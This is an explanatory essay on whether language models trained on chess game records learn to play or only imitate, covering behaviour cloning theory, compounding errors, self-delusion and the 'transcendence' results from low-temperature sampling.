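# Do language models trained on game records learn to play, or only to imitate the text?

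## What it would mean to learn the policy behind a game record

Chess players write their games down as text, with a short code for each move. A language model learns to predict text, so one trained on chess records spends much of its training predicting which move a player chose next. This raises the question of whether it learns to play chess or only to produce text that looks like chess. *ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives a confident answer to part of that question. Recordings of robots or video games consist largely of images and control signals, but chess positions and moves can be written entirely as text. The paper therefore says that "we can directly treat chess as a text game", and that ordinary language modelling over game records already covers the objective of learning to play by imitation.

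The claim is narrower than it first appears. Feng and colleagues made it about their collection of game records, not about the books, forum posts and commentary they also used to train the model. The claim is also about an objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. Two networks can reach the same score on an objective by different internal methods, and most of the disagreement is about those methods.

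### Two objectives that look like one

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, usually written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. In chess, the situation is the position on the board and the actions are the legal moves. A beginner has a policy, and so does Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human. Researchers use Stockfish as an opponent, to evaluate moves and to generate training data.

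Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to learn a policy from someone else. A researcher records what a demonstrator saw and what the demonstrator did, then trains a model to give those actions high probability. Training minimises

−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

over every recorded decision. The method needs no rulebook, no reward and no practice games.

Next-token prediction, or causal language modelling, works on text. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model learns to give high probability to each token given only the tokens before it. Training minimises

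−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Stöckl (2021), in *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess*, explained why the two sums coincide on chess records. Adding a word to the record amounts to making a move, and the earlier moves are enough to reconstruct the board. So wherever a move is due, the text so far determines the position s and the next few tokens spell the move a, which is all the ChessGPT claim requires.

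A reader can work out the board position from a game record only by knowing the rules and replaying the moves. Behaviour cloning usually gives the network the position, whereas next-token prediction gives it only the list of moves, so the network must either reconstruct the position or predict the next move without it.

Any program that assigns probabilities to moves has a policy, including a program that picks at random. A usable policy is more interesting. It keeps choosing legal and reasonably good moves when the model itself plays, including in positions absent from its training data. Every training position comes from somebody else's game, but when the model plays, its own moves help determine the positions it faces, and one odd move can lead to boards that no player in the training data ever reached. Researchers call this difference between the situations in training and those a model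 meets in play "distribution shift."

Experimenters measure usability partly by the legal-move rate, the share of a model's proposed moves that the rules allow, and partly by results against opponents. Both measures depend on how a move is chosen from the model's probabilities, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At a low temperature the model almost always plays its most probable move, and raising the temperature makes it play other moves more often.

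### One line of a game record

Most chess databases store games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a plain-text format that readers of the newsgroup rec.games.chess defined in the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994). A PGN game begins with tags for details such as the players, date and result. The moves follow, usually written as a piece letter and a destination square, so Nf3 moves a knight to f3, while e4, with no piece letter, moves a pawn to e4. Comments go in curly braces.

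The chess server Lichess publishes its rated games in this format, 7.9 billion games of standard chess through June 2026, and illustrates it with a short game between "Abbot" and "Costello". White's eleventh move and Black's reply look like this:

```
11. Nbd2?? { [%eval -3.15] [%clk 0:00:14] } 11... h6
```

PGN lists moves and leaves the board to the reader. Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN) does the opposite. One line of FEN describes one position, row by row from Black's side, with capitals for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. After the board come the side to move, the castling rights and any square open to an en passant capture. Here is the position in which White chose that knight move:

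```
r1b1kb1r/2qp1ppp/2n1p3/pp1nP1B1/8/2PQ1N2/PPB2PPP/RN2K2R w KQkq -
```

A model given the PGN receives only the twenty moves that led to this position, not this line. The table below splits the PGN line at convenient points. Real models split it less neatly; Stöckl's used about two tokens per move.

| Text | Kind | What a good prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| `11.` | formatting | counting |
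| `N` | move choice | the position and what players tend to do in it; six knight moves are legal |
| `b` | move choice and spelling | both white knights can reach d2, so the notation has to specify which one |
| `d2` | move, already settled | after "Nb", no other legal move remains |
| `??` | commentary | how bad the move was |
| `{ [%eval` | formatting | the habits of the file |
| `-3.15` | commentary | who is winning and by how much, in pawns, from White's side; the "??" has already narrowed it |
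| `] [%clk` | formatting | the habits of the file |
| `0:00:14` | commentary | White's previous clock reading, 18 seconds |
| `] } 11...` | formatting | a rule that Black's move gets its own number after a comment |
| `h6` | move choice | the position again: a white bishop stands on g5, and this pawn move attacks it |

The probability of the whole move Nbd2 is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: p(N) × p(b | N) × p(d2 | Nb). These products make up the policy. The rest of the text in the line also adds to the training loss, but it doesn't represent a decision by either player.

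Some of the notation, like the choice of move, depends on the board position. The "b" in Nbd2 is there only because two knights could move to d2. The PGN standard omits the letter if a pin stops one of them from moving, and it requires a plus sign or a hash after any move that gives check or mate. The clock reading requires no knowledge of chess. A model could therefore get a good average score over all tokens while doing poorly on the few that require chess knowledge, or the reverse.

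The line also contains information that neither player had during the game. Stockfish produced the evaluation of −3.15, down from −0.12 a move earlier, and the "??" marks the same drop. Costello saw neither when choosing h6. The header is worse, because it gives the result, 0-1, before the first move. Behaviour cloning predicts a demonstrator's action from what the demonstrator saw, but a model trained on raw PGN also conditions on the annotations and the result. It can learn to expect a punishing reply after "??" without working out why the move was a mistake. This is a form of causal confusion, in which a model predicts a demonstrator's action from a cue that accompanies the action but does not cause it, and that cue is missing when the model plays a live game.

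How much this leak matters depends on the data. Only about 6% of Lichess games carry engine evaluations, but every game has a result tag. Feng and colleagues kept headers and comments in their game data, arguing that they help policy learning. Stöckl kept only the moves, which removes the leak but also any direct statement of who is playing.

That statement is usually a rating. An Elo rating measures playing strength from results, and the gap between two players' ratings gives an expected score. White, rated 2100, would be expected to score about 64% of the points against Black, rated 2000. The PGN standard reserves the WhiteElo and BlackElo tags for ratings from the international chess federation. Lichess fills them with Glicko-2 ratings, which come from a related system and a different pool of players, so a Lichess rating of 2000 is not equivalent to a federation rating of 2000.

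The sample game's result shows another limit of reading moves alone. Stockfish rated Black well ahead, but White lost on time without being checkmated, having had two seconds left after the thirteenth move.

### Five things a trained model might have acquired

Suppose a trained model meets the position above and produces a sensible move. Quite different things inside the network could lie behind it:

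1. Recall: the network has stored games, or long stretches of them, and continues whichever one matches.
2. Surface statistics: it has absorbed which tokens tend to follow which, without tracking the position.
3. A tracked board plus the typical player: it works out the position from the moves and gives the move that players in the data usually make there.
4. A tracked board plus a particular player: it also estimates who is playing, from rating tags or from the quality of the moves so far, and gives that player's move.
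5. Choice by consequences: it selects moves for where they lead, whoever might or might not have played them.

Recall is the easiest possibility to test, because it fails once a game is new. A network that has learned general regularities, even shallow ones, should still produce plausible moves in games it has never seen. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this on the board game Othello. They removed every training game that began with one of the four possible first moves, a quarter of the game tree, and the model's top choice on test games was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. Stöckl had chess models continue from common openings, from positions ten moves into unseen games, and from positions after ten random moves. A model could continue the common openings from recall. From the random positions, his models made only a few correct moves on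 average before an illegal one.

Surface statistics can often predict chess moves because many sequences are common. In the sample game, White's bishop goes to g5, Black plays h6 and the bishop drops back to h4. A model could predict that retreat from the tokens "Bg5" and "h6" without tracking any other piece. If a model does track the board, its moves should stay legal even where the usual pattern is misleading. One of Stöckl's models failed this test in a middlegame position from a famous game. The last capture had taken place on the d-file, and the model favoured recapturing there with a rook or queen, though no such recapture was legal.

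Another test compares two games that reach the same position through different move orders. A model that tracks the board should put its probability on the same set of legal moves in both, while a model that relies on token patterns may not. Researchers can also look inside the network for a world model, an internal representation of the state of the game and of how moves change it. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts what is on a given square from the network's activations. In an intervention, they then change those activations and check whether the predicted moves change to match the altered board.

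To tell the typical player from a particular one, an experimenter holds the position fixed and varies the evidence about who is playing. Raising the ratings in the header, or replacing a clumsy route to the position with a competent one, should leave the legal moves alone and shift the preferences among them. A model of the typical player would show no such shift. (ChessGPT's own base model showed next to none when its makers varied the rating.)

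It is hardest to establish whether a model chooses moves for their consequences. A model could beat the players in its training data just by imitating their most common choices, which leave out the blunders that each player makes separately. Better evidence would come from positions where players of every strength tend to make the same mistake and the refutation does not appear until a few moves later. A faithful imitator would make the mistake too, but a model that chooses moves for their consequences should avoid it, even when the header describes a weak player.

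The same network can fit different descriptions at different points in a game. It might reproduce a memorized opening, track the board for twenty moves, and then fall back on common moves once the position gets complicated.

The list also shows that a model can both learn to play and imitate. A model that tracks the board and gives the typical player's move is imitating, but it also has a policy, quite possibly a usable one. The same is true of a model that matches its moves to a particular player. The distinction between playing and imitating still matters at the two ends of the list, where the questions are whether the network imitates players' decisions in positions or merely the text that records them, and whether it ever does more than imitate.

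### Who leans which way

The training objective alone doesn't settle whether a model has learned to play. A sceptic may argue that the model only predicts the next token, but Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, call this the Re-description Fallacy, because describing what a network does as next-token prediction leaves open which mechanism makes the predictions. The same objection applies to an enthusiast who argues that the model has learned to play because next-token prediction on chess records is behaviour cloning. Millière and Buckner are also wary of behaviour as evidence, since a model can score well through a mechanism other than the one the test was meant to detect, and can make some errors despite having the ability.

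Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) come closest to the surface-statistics view in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, although they were writing about human language, not chess. They argued that languages pair form with meaning but the training data contain "only form", so a language model stitches together sequences according to how they combine, without reference to meaning. This argument is harder to apply to chess records. What a sentence means depends on a world outside the text, whereas the position after ten moves follows from those moves and the rules. The record doesn't state the rules, but their effects appear throughout it because the PGN standard bars illegal moves from the move list (though Lichess lists seven old games with illegal castling among its known errors). Form alone could therefore be enough, in principle, to recover the board. Li and colleagues, who lean towards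 board tracking, built their Othello model to investigate whether training actually recovers it.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward, accepts that language models imitate but denies that this amounts to much. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described them as learning from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", a description that also fits behaviour cloning. In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and they have no goal that would make one output right and another wrong. Patel objected that imitating so much text would require a model of the world.

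Sutton's first distinction is less clear in chess, because every other move in a game record is the opponent's. A model that predicts Black's reply is also predicting what the world does next from White's point of view. His point about goals holds up better. Training treats Nbd2 as correct because Abbot played it, and penalizes the model for giving any probability to a better move.

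## Theory: what predicting the next move can and cannot recover

The claim that language modelling covers imitation is based on a few lines of correct algebra. Most of the theory in this area concerns questions the algebra leaves open.

### Splitting the loss

The language-modelling loss adds up −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over every token in the record. Call the k-th move mₖ and the text before it hₖ. The probabilities of a move's tokens multiply, so their logarithms add up to log p(mₖ | hₖ), and the loss becomes

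loss = −Σ log p(mₖ | hₖ) − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the first sum runs over moves and the second over the tokens that belong to no move. The first sum is the behaviour-cloning loss, with the text so far as the observation. No approximation went into it.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats all next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment appends that token to the text. Under this definition, writing a clock time in a game record is an action, just as writing a move is.

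A move list holds slightly more information than a FEN line, as Junkin and Nathanson (2025) note in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*. A chess game is drawn when the same position occurs three times, so perfect play depends on earlier positions, which FEN leaves out. Even so, move lists seem to be harder to learn from. Junkin and Nathanson trained two character-level models of the same size, one on move lists and one on board positions. The board model picked Stockfish's top move over 60% of the time, against about 40% for the move-list model. That fits the idea that reconstructing the board is difficult, though the two models also differed in their training games and in how they could attend to the input.

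The identity also doesn't determine how a model should behave where the data run out. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on a database of about a billion games, but still considered it extremely unlikely that the data cover the possibilities beyond about move 15. After that, a model mostly encounters move histories that are absent from the database. The training loss doesn't directly constrain its moves there, so any good move has to come from generalisation.

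The training loss also includes tokens that aren't moves, such as clock readings. A network with unlimited capacity could fit every context separately, so learning to predict clock readings wouldn't make its move predictions worse. A real network uses the same weights for both, so learning one can interfere with the other. Junkin and Nathanson avoided this problem in their board-based training by computing the loss only on move tokens. That isn't obviously better for annotated games, since learning to predict an engine's evaluation might teach a network something useful about the position.

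### Whose policy the model learns

A chess database contains games by a great many players, but the model has only one p. With unlimited data and capacity, the loss is lowest when p equals the true frequency of each move after each history. Suppose player i follows policy πᵢ, and let P(i | h) be the probability that the person to move is player i, given the text h. Adding up over players gives

p*(m | h) = Σ P(i | h) πᵢ(m | h).

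The ideal predictor is therefore an average of the players' policies. Zhang and colleagues derived the equal-weight version by assuming that a player drawn uniformly at random chooses the move in each position. They called this a simplification and left other weightings to later work. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) allows the weights to differ, depending on how likely each expert is to have produced the input.

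Game records need the general version, because the text contains the player's own earlier moves. If the opponent's moves carry no extra information about who is playing, Bayes' rule gives

P(i | h) ∝ P(i) × Π πᵢ(mₖ | hₖ),

with the product taken over the moves this player has made so far. Every move shifts the weights towards the players who would have been likely to make it.

An average of many players' policies may not resemble any one player's. If half the players always castle kingside and half always castle queenside, the ideal predictor gives each side equal probability, even though each player always chooses the same side. Under some conditions, a model that always chooses the most probable move can still play better than every player in its training data.

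### One blunder, worked through

Suppose a database contains the same number of games by each of two players, Strong and Weak. In one early position, Strong blunders 2% of the time and Weak blunders 20% of the time. A later position has one best move and one tempting mistake. Strong plays the best move 80% of the time and the mistake 15% of the time, while Weak plays the best move 30% of the time and the mistake 60% of the time. Suppose also that the later position is the same whether or not the player blundered earlier, perhaps because the opponent missed the blunder and the game reached the same position by another route.

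After a blunder, the weight on Strong is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20), or about 9%. The ideal predictor then gives the best move a probability of 0.09 × 0.80 + 0.91 × 0.30, which is about 35%.

| Earlier move | Weight on Strong | Best move | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the text | 50% | 55% | 38% |
| Sound | 55% | 58% | 35% |
| Blunder | 9% | 35% | 56% |

The board and the two players' habits are the same in all three rows. Only the evidence about who is playing changes, and this reverses the model's first choice. Lowering the temperature doesn't prevent the mistake in the last row, because the mistake is the most probable move there.

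A rating tag would help. If the header made Strong 99% likely from the start, the same blunder would lower its weight only to 91%, and the best move would still have a probability of about 75%. These figures assume an ideal predictor, and a real network may track ratings badly or not at all.

The drop in the last row is correct as prediction and is a problem only if the goal is to play like Strong. The ideal predictor reproduces the database's mix of complete games when its moves are sampled at their original probabilities and its opponents are like those in the database. Over many games, this is equivalent to drawing a player at random for each game and playing the whole game as that person.

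Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found a related problem in models that receive the desired outcome in advance, as a chess model does when the header records that White won. Their example is a game of three rounds in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of all games start with a heart and win, while only an eighth consist of three diamonds. A perfect predictor, given that the game was won, therefore starts with a heart two times out of three, even though if it started with a diamond it would play two more and always win.

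The predictor rates the first move by how the players in the data would have followed it up, even though it will play the follow-up itself. In chess, it would underrate a sound sacrifice that needs several accurate moves afterwards if most of the players who tried it went wrong. A larger model or more of the same data wouldn't help, because the prediction is already perfect. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own games, again conditioned on winning, corrects the problem and leads in the limit to optimal play, though the model is then no longer learning only from other people's records.

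### How errors compound

The discussion so far has assumed a perfect predictor. A real one makes mistakes, and when it plays a game, its mistakes become part of its input.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the standard analysis. Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε per step, measured on situations that the expert visits. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost over T steps. Then

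J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The square arises because the clone has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can lead to errors on up to T steps. After a mistake, the clone may end up in a situation the expert never faced, where its training doesn't help and it can get every remaining step wrong.

The bound is a worst case, but some problems do behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. A model that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous output would average 0.4 mistakes over 40 steps if it were always given that output. Fed its own outputs instead, it averages about 6.4, because one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip cancels the first.

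The remedy Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works like this:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let that policy act, and note the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
4. Retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

The expert's advice now covers the situations that the learner's own mistakes produce. The bound on the extra loss falls from T²ε to about uTε, where ε is now the error in those situations and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Chess has positions where an expert can recover from a mistake within a few moves and positions where a single mistake is fatal. When recovery is that quick, u is small and the bound grows linearly with T, but when a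 single mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

A file of old games can't supply step 3, because the players aren't available to say what they would have done in the strange positions a model reaches. Stockfish could supply the moves instead, but the model would then be learning Stockfish's policy rather than the players'.

### When ordinary cloning is enough

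For more than a decade, the quadratic bound made plain behaviour cloning look inferior to methods such as DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the penalty came from the analysis and from the choice of loss. The choice of loss matters for language models because they use the logarithmic loss, whereas the older theory counted wrong actions.

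The probability of a complete game is the product of the policy's move probabilities and the probabilities of everything else that happens, such as the opponent's replies. The choice of policy doesn't affect the second group. So minimising the log loss on moves amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole games. Standard statistical theory then bounds how far the clone's games lie from the expert's. The measure is the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions agree and reaches its maximum when they have nothing in common. With probability at least 1 − δ,

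D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded games and |Π| the number of policies the learner could choose from. The length of the game appears nowhere.

Foster and colleagues then had to show that similar games imply similar results. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, they consider the probability that clone and expert ever choose differently during a game. Until they first disagree, both have passed through the same situations, so this probability is the same whether it is computed over the expert's games or the clone's. In the older argument, moving from the expert's situations to the clone's multiplied the bound by T. The new argument avoids that factor, and the loss in performance is at most 4R·D², where R is the largest total reward a game can bring.

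The result depends on three assumptions, and two of them hold comfortably for a transformer trained on chess games. First, the total reward must stay bounded as games get longer, and a chess game has one result however long it lasts. Second, the range of candidate policies must not grow with the length of the game. Separate rules for move 1, move 2 and so on would break that condition, but a transformer uses the same weights for every move.

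The remaining assumption, realisability, is the doubtful one. It requires that the network can represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the clone the same architecture as the expert. Longer episodes then did not make the clone noticeably worse on a simulated walking task or an Atari game. Longer strings did make it worse on a small language task, closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert, which needed a more complex network to handle longer strings. A model trained on Lichess games can't be given the same architecture as its experts, because they are human players.

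The theorem's guarantee is also weaker for human games than for those of a consistent expert, because people vary their moves. When an expert's moves vary, the error can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, where n is the number of games, so halving it can take four times as many games. The guarantee also assumes that the clone plays in the same environment as the expert. For a model trained on Lichess games, the opponents must reply as Lichess players do. The guarantee doesn't cover matches against Stockfish or games that start from randomly scrambled positions.

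The guarantee for cloning covers matching the players as recorded, including their mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to recover the player without the mistakes. In its model, a clean expert chooses the action at each step with probability 1 − η, and noise determines it with probability η. Learning the clean expert from recordings alone can take a number of games that grows like (1 − η)^−(T + 2), where T is the number of steps. Over 40 steps, that multiplies the data needed by about 80 when η is 10%, and by nearly 12,000 when it is 20%. If the learner can act for itself and consult the noisy expert along the way, much as in DAgger, the growth is only polynomial. These are worst cases, constructed so that learning about one situation helps little with another. Chess positions have a lot in common, so the figures don't predict how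 much data chess would require, but they do show that how well cloning works depends on whether the goal is to reproduce the recorded play or the play without its mistakes.

### When the network cannot represent the players

Rohatgi and colleagues studied the case where the doubtful assumption fails, so that no setting of the network reproduces the expert exactly but some setting comes close. Ideally, training would find that setting or one nearly as good. They measure the shortfall by a factor C, where the trained model's squared Hellinger distance from the expert is at most C times that of the best available model, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

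For next-token prediction with the log loss, C can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, even with unlimited data. Another estimator keeps C constant, but it is impractical for large networks because it has to compare every candidate model with every other over whole sequences. Any method that fits the model one step at a time can suffer the same linear growth, even with a modified loss. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the proof of this last result, because the best model's error in the example it uses is exponentially small.

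*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the mechanism. A model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 1. Nearly all sequences consist of T fair coin flips, for which θ = 0 gives exactly the right probabilities. The remaining fraction, 1/T, consist entirely of ones, which a high θ predicts better. θ = 0 does very well when whole sequences are compared, since it fails only on the rare kind. But log loss adds up the error on every token. A rare sequence contributes T badly predicted tokens, which makes up for its rarity, while raising θ changes the prediction for each coin flip only slightly. Maximum likelihood therefore picks θ = 1, which makes the model noticeably wrong on almost every sequence.

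Something similar could happen with annotated games. The few that include engine evaluations and clock times have far more tokens per move than bare ones, so a network short of capacity could predict ordinary moves less accurately in order to fit the annotated games. But a transformer with millions of parameters has much more capacity than a model with one, and the example doesn't show how large the effect would be. Jiang and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that holds the factor to about √T for simple models of this family. They proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm restricted to the same models can do better at every model size.

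Some experimental evidence suggests that misspecification, the statisticians' term for a learner being unable to represent the expert, is a more basic cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that behaviour cloning got markedly worse over longer horizons when the learner was misspecified, and that DAgger suffered less. Foster and colleagues obtained flat curves when the learner could represent the expert.

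If a chess network can represent something very close to the players' policies, its errors need not compound over a long game. They may compound if it can't, perhaps because it tracks the board imperfectly once many pieces have moved. We can't tell from theory which case applies to a given network.

### When the text leaves out what the players knew

Even a perfect predictor with unlimited data can't avoid another kind of failure, which occurs when the players acted on something the record omits.

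In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on records that list the box opened and its contents, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that whoever opens a box finds the prize.

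Now the model chooses. It picks a box at random, because that is what the records suggest, and then predicts a prize with certainty. When the expert opened box 1, that was excellent evidence that the prize was in box 1. When the model opens it, it is no evidence at all, but the text looks the same either way. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. With θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what happens next, the model updates its beliefs as

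P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a),

when it should leave out the middle term, because its own choice did not depend on θ.

The effect can ruin a long run of decisions. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert who knows which of five slot machines pays best and plays it 60% of the time. An imitator that treated its own past choices as evidence tended to repeat them. In one run it settled on the wrong machine after two rounds and stayed there for the remaining eighteen. Imitators that learned only from the payouts kept exploring and mostly drifted towards the best machine.

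Card games have the same structure. Suppose a record of poker hands lists the bets but not the cards. Strong players raise more often with strong hands, so a raise in the record is evidence of a strong hand. A model that raises by chance will then bet as if it held one. More records of the same kind only strengthen this association. An expert who can see the cards would help by saying what to do after the model's own bets. This resembles DAgger, which repairs a policy that is weak in unfamiliar situations, but here the policy goes wrong even when it predicts the expert perfectly.

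Chess largely avoids this problem. Both players see the whole board, and the moves determine the position, so there are no hidden cards for a model to infer wrongly from its own moves. A knight moved to d2 is on d2 regardless of who chose the move or why. Ortega and colleagues say that conditioning on past actions is harmless when no hidden factor influences them, and that condition holds as far as the board is concerned.

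Chess records do hide who is playing. Douglas and colleagues point out that a model's own actions can act as false evidence about who is acting, just as they can about the state of the world. In the example of Strong and Weak, a model that blunders by chance goes on to play like someone who blunders. The damage is more limited than in poker, because who is playing doesn't affect what a move does to the board. But the false evidence can affect what the model expects from its opponent. Lichess tends to pair players of similar strength, so in its records a blunder by White is also weak evidence that Black is not very good. A model that learned this pattern would expect weaker replies after its own blunder, even when playing against Stockfish.

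## Playing strength of models trained only on game records

In an early attempt, described in *The Chess Transformer* (2020), Noever, Ciolino and Kalin fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, on about 2.8 million games in PGN. The resulting model played recognisable openings, but about 10% of its moves were illegal, so the program for playing against it used a rules library to filter them out. Its play also got weaker as the game went on. One sample game follows a standard line of the Sicilian Defence for eight moves, but by move 18 a white pawn captures straight ahead on its own file, which is illegal.

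Noever and colleagues questioned their own result, asking whether a Markov chain, a program that picks each move according to what usually follows the last few, could also fool a casual observer, and whether language models were "mere parrots". This was hard to settle. For example, one of their checks found that the higher-rated player won 70.9% of the games the model generated, but the ratings and the result both come at the start of the text, so a model could learn to make them agree without knowing any chess.

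Later models, trained from scratch on chess alone, did better with far fewer parameters. They usually processed the text one character at a time and trained on many more games. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models with 50 million parameters each, counting any game with an illegal move as a loss. Depending on the model, 78% to 87% of the games against Stockfish had no illegal move. At forty moves per game, a model that gets through 80% of its games without an illegal move makes about one illegal move in 180.

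### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Once a model can finish its games, researchers can compare its rating with those of the players it learned from. It might seem that an imitator can't do better than the best of them. Zhang and colleagues worked out when it can, and called this transcendence. Let r(x, m) be the reward for playing move m in position x, such as the chance of winning afterwards, and let R(f) be the average reward that a player f earns over a set of test positions. A model f̂ trained on players f₁, …, fₖ transcends them if

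R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ).

Their first result is negative. With every player weighted equally, the ideal predictor is their plain average, and average reward is linear in the move probabilities, so

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

At temperature 1, a model plays each move with the probability it has learned. Its performance is then an average over the players in its data, so it can't play better than the best of them.

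This proof doesn't apply when the temperature is lowered, because that changes the probabilities non-linearly. At temperature τ, the model plays move m with probability proportional to p(m)^(1/τ), so small leads in probability grow as τ falls. Suppose two players face a position with one good move and two tempting mistakes. Each plays the good move 40% of the time, but they favour different mistakes.

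| Who chooses | Good move | Mistake A | Mistake B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Second player | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Model, temperature 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Model, temperature 0.5 | 47% | 26% | 26% |
| Model, temperature 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote. The good move wins because it is the only one both players support. Neither player would gain from always playing their own favourite move, since each one's favourite is a mistake. But if both players preferred mistake A, the model would choose it 60% of the time at temperature 1 and nearly 100% of the time at a low temperature, where it would play worse than either player.

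Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence exactly when always playing the most probable move beats the best player. They give the examples of a single player who knows the best move but sometimes picks at random, and of several players who are each perfect in some positions and random in the rest.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tests the voting argument on made-up facts, where the experimenters could control the errors. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on the experts' statements answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, while at temperature 1 such models stayed close to the experts' level. Real people often share misconceptions, so independent mistakes make this a favourable case for the argument.

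The follow-up also shows that the negative result depends on weighting every player equally in every position. Suppose one player scores 0.8 in open positions and 0.4 in closed ones, and another does the reverse. Each averages 0.6 over an even mix of the two. If each supplies 90% of the records in the positions that suit them, the model averages 0.76, even at temperature 1. The model can outperform both players this way only if the position is evidence of who is playing and the better player in that position appears there more often.

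### The experiment with rating caps

To test the voting argument on chess, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023. They trained one only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. The training text included the moves and the result but no ratings. Each model played 100 games against each of three Stockfish levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

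At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though another passage gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. These two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at individual moves in 100 games between the model capped at 1000 and Stockfish's level 1. In each position, they compared the model's move with 100 moves sampled from it at temperature 1, and they repeated the comparison for a temperature of 0.75.

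| Temperature | Chance of winning after the move | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three | In Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The gain averages only about two percentage points per move. The temperature makes little difference in most positions but adds more than five points in some. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

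Zhang and colleagues suggest that less diverse training games explain why the model capped at 1500 failed to improve on its players. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player may not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. To check, they measured the entropy of players' moves, which is high when players spread their choices over many moves and low when they agree. Entropy fell as the cap rose, as their explanation predicts.

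This evidence is fairly weak because it compares only three datasets and covers only positions common enough to have more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middlegame. High entropy can also mean that a position has several good moves, and that kind of diversity doesn't help a vote.

A simpler but unlikely explanation is that networks of this size can't get much beyond 1500 whatever the data. *CHSM8* (2026), which describes a chess transformer that follows written prompts about playing style, provides some indirect evidence against this. Its base model outperformed the model capped at 1500 by 363 rating points, but outperformed a model the same size as the capped one, which Adam Karvonen had trained on Lichess games without a rating cap, by only 166. Karvonen's model is therefore probably about 200 points stronger than the capped one, though the two may differ in training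 time as well as data.

Zhang and colleagues describe transcendence as "just denoising of errors" and say that it provides no evidence of novel reasoning or of solutions that human experts couldn't devise. The voting argument supports this reading, because the move that wins the vote has to be one that the players already choose fairly often.

### Whether the source limits the student

Junkin and Nathanson appear to contradict all this. They write that a model's skill is "upper-bounded by the skill of the oracle", meaning whoever produced the games. They reason that as the training loss approaches zero, the model's moves approach the oracle's.

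They are right about an oracle that always plays the same move in the same position. A low temperature has no variation to remove, so a perfect copy plays exactly as well as the oracle. Their data come close to this case, because a full-strength Stockfish played White in every training game and the model played only White in their tests.

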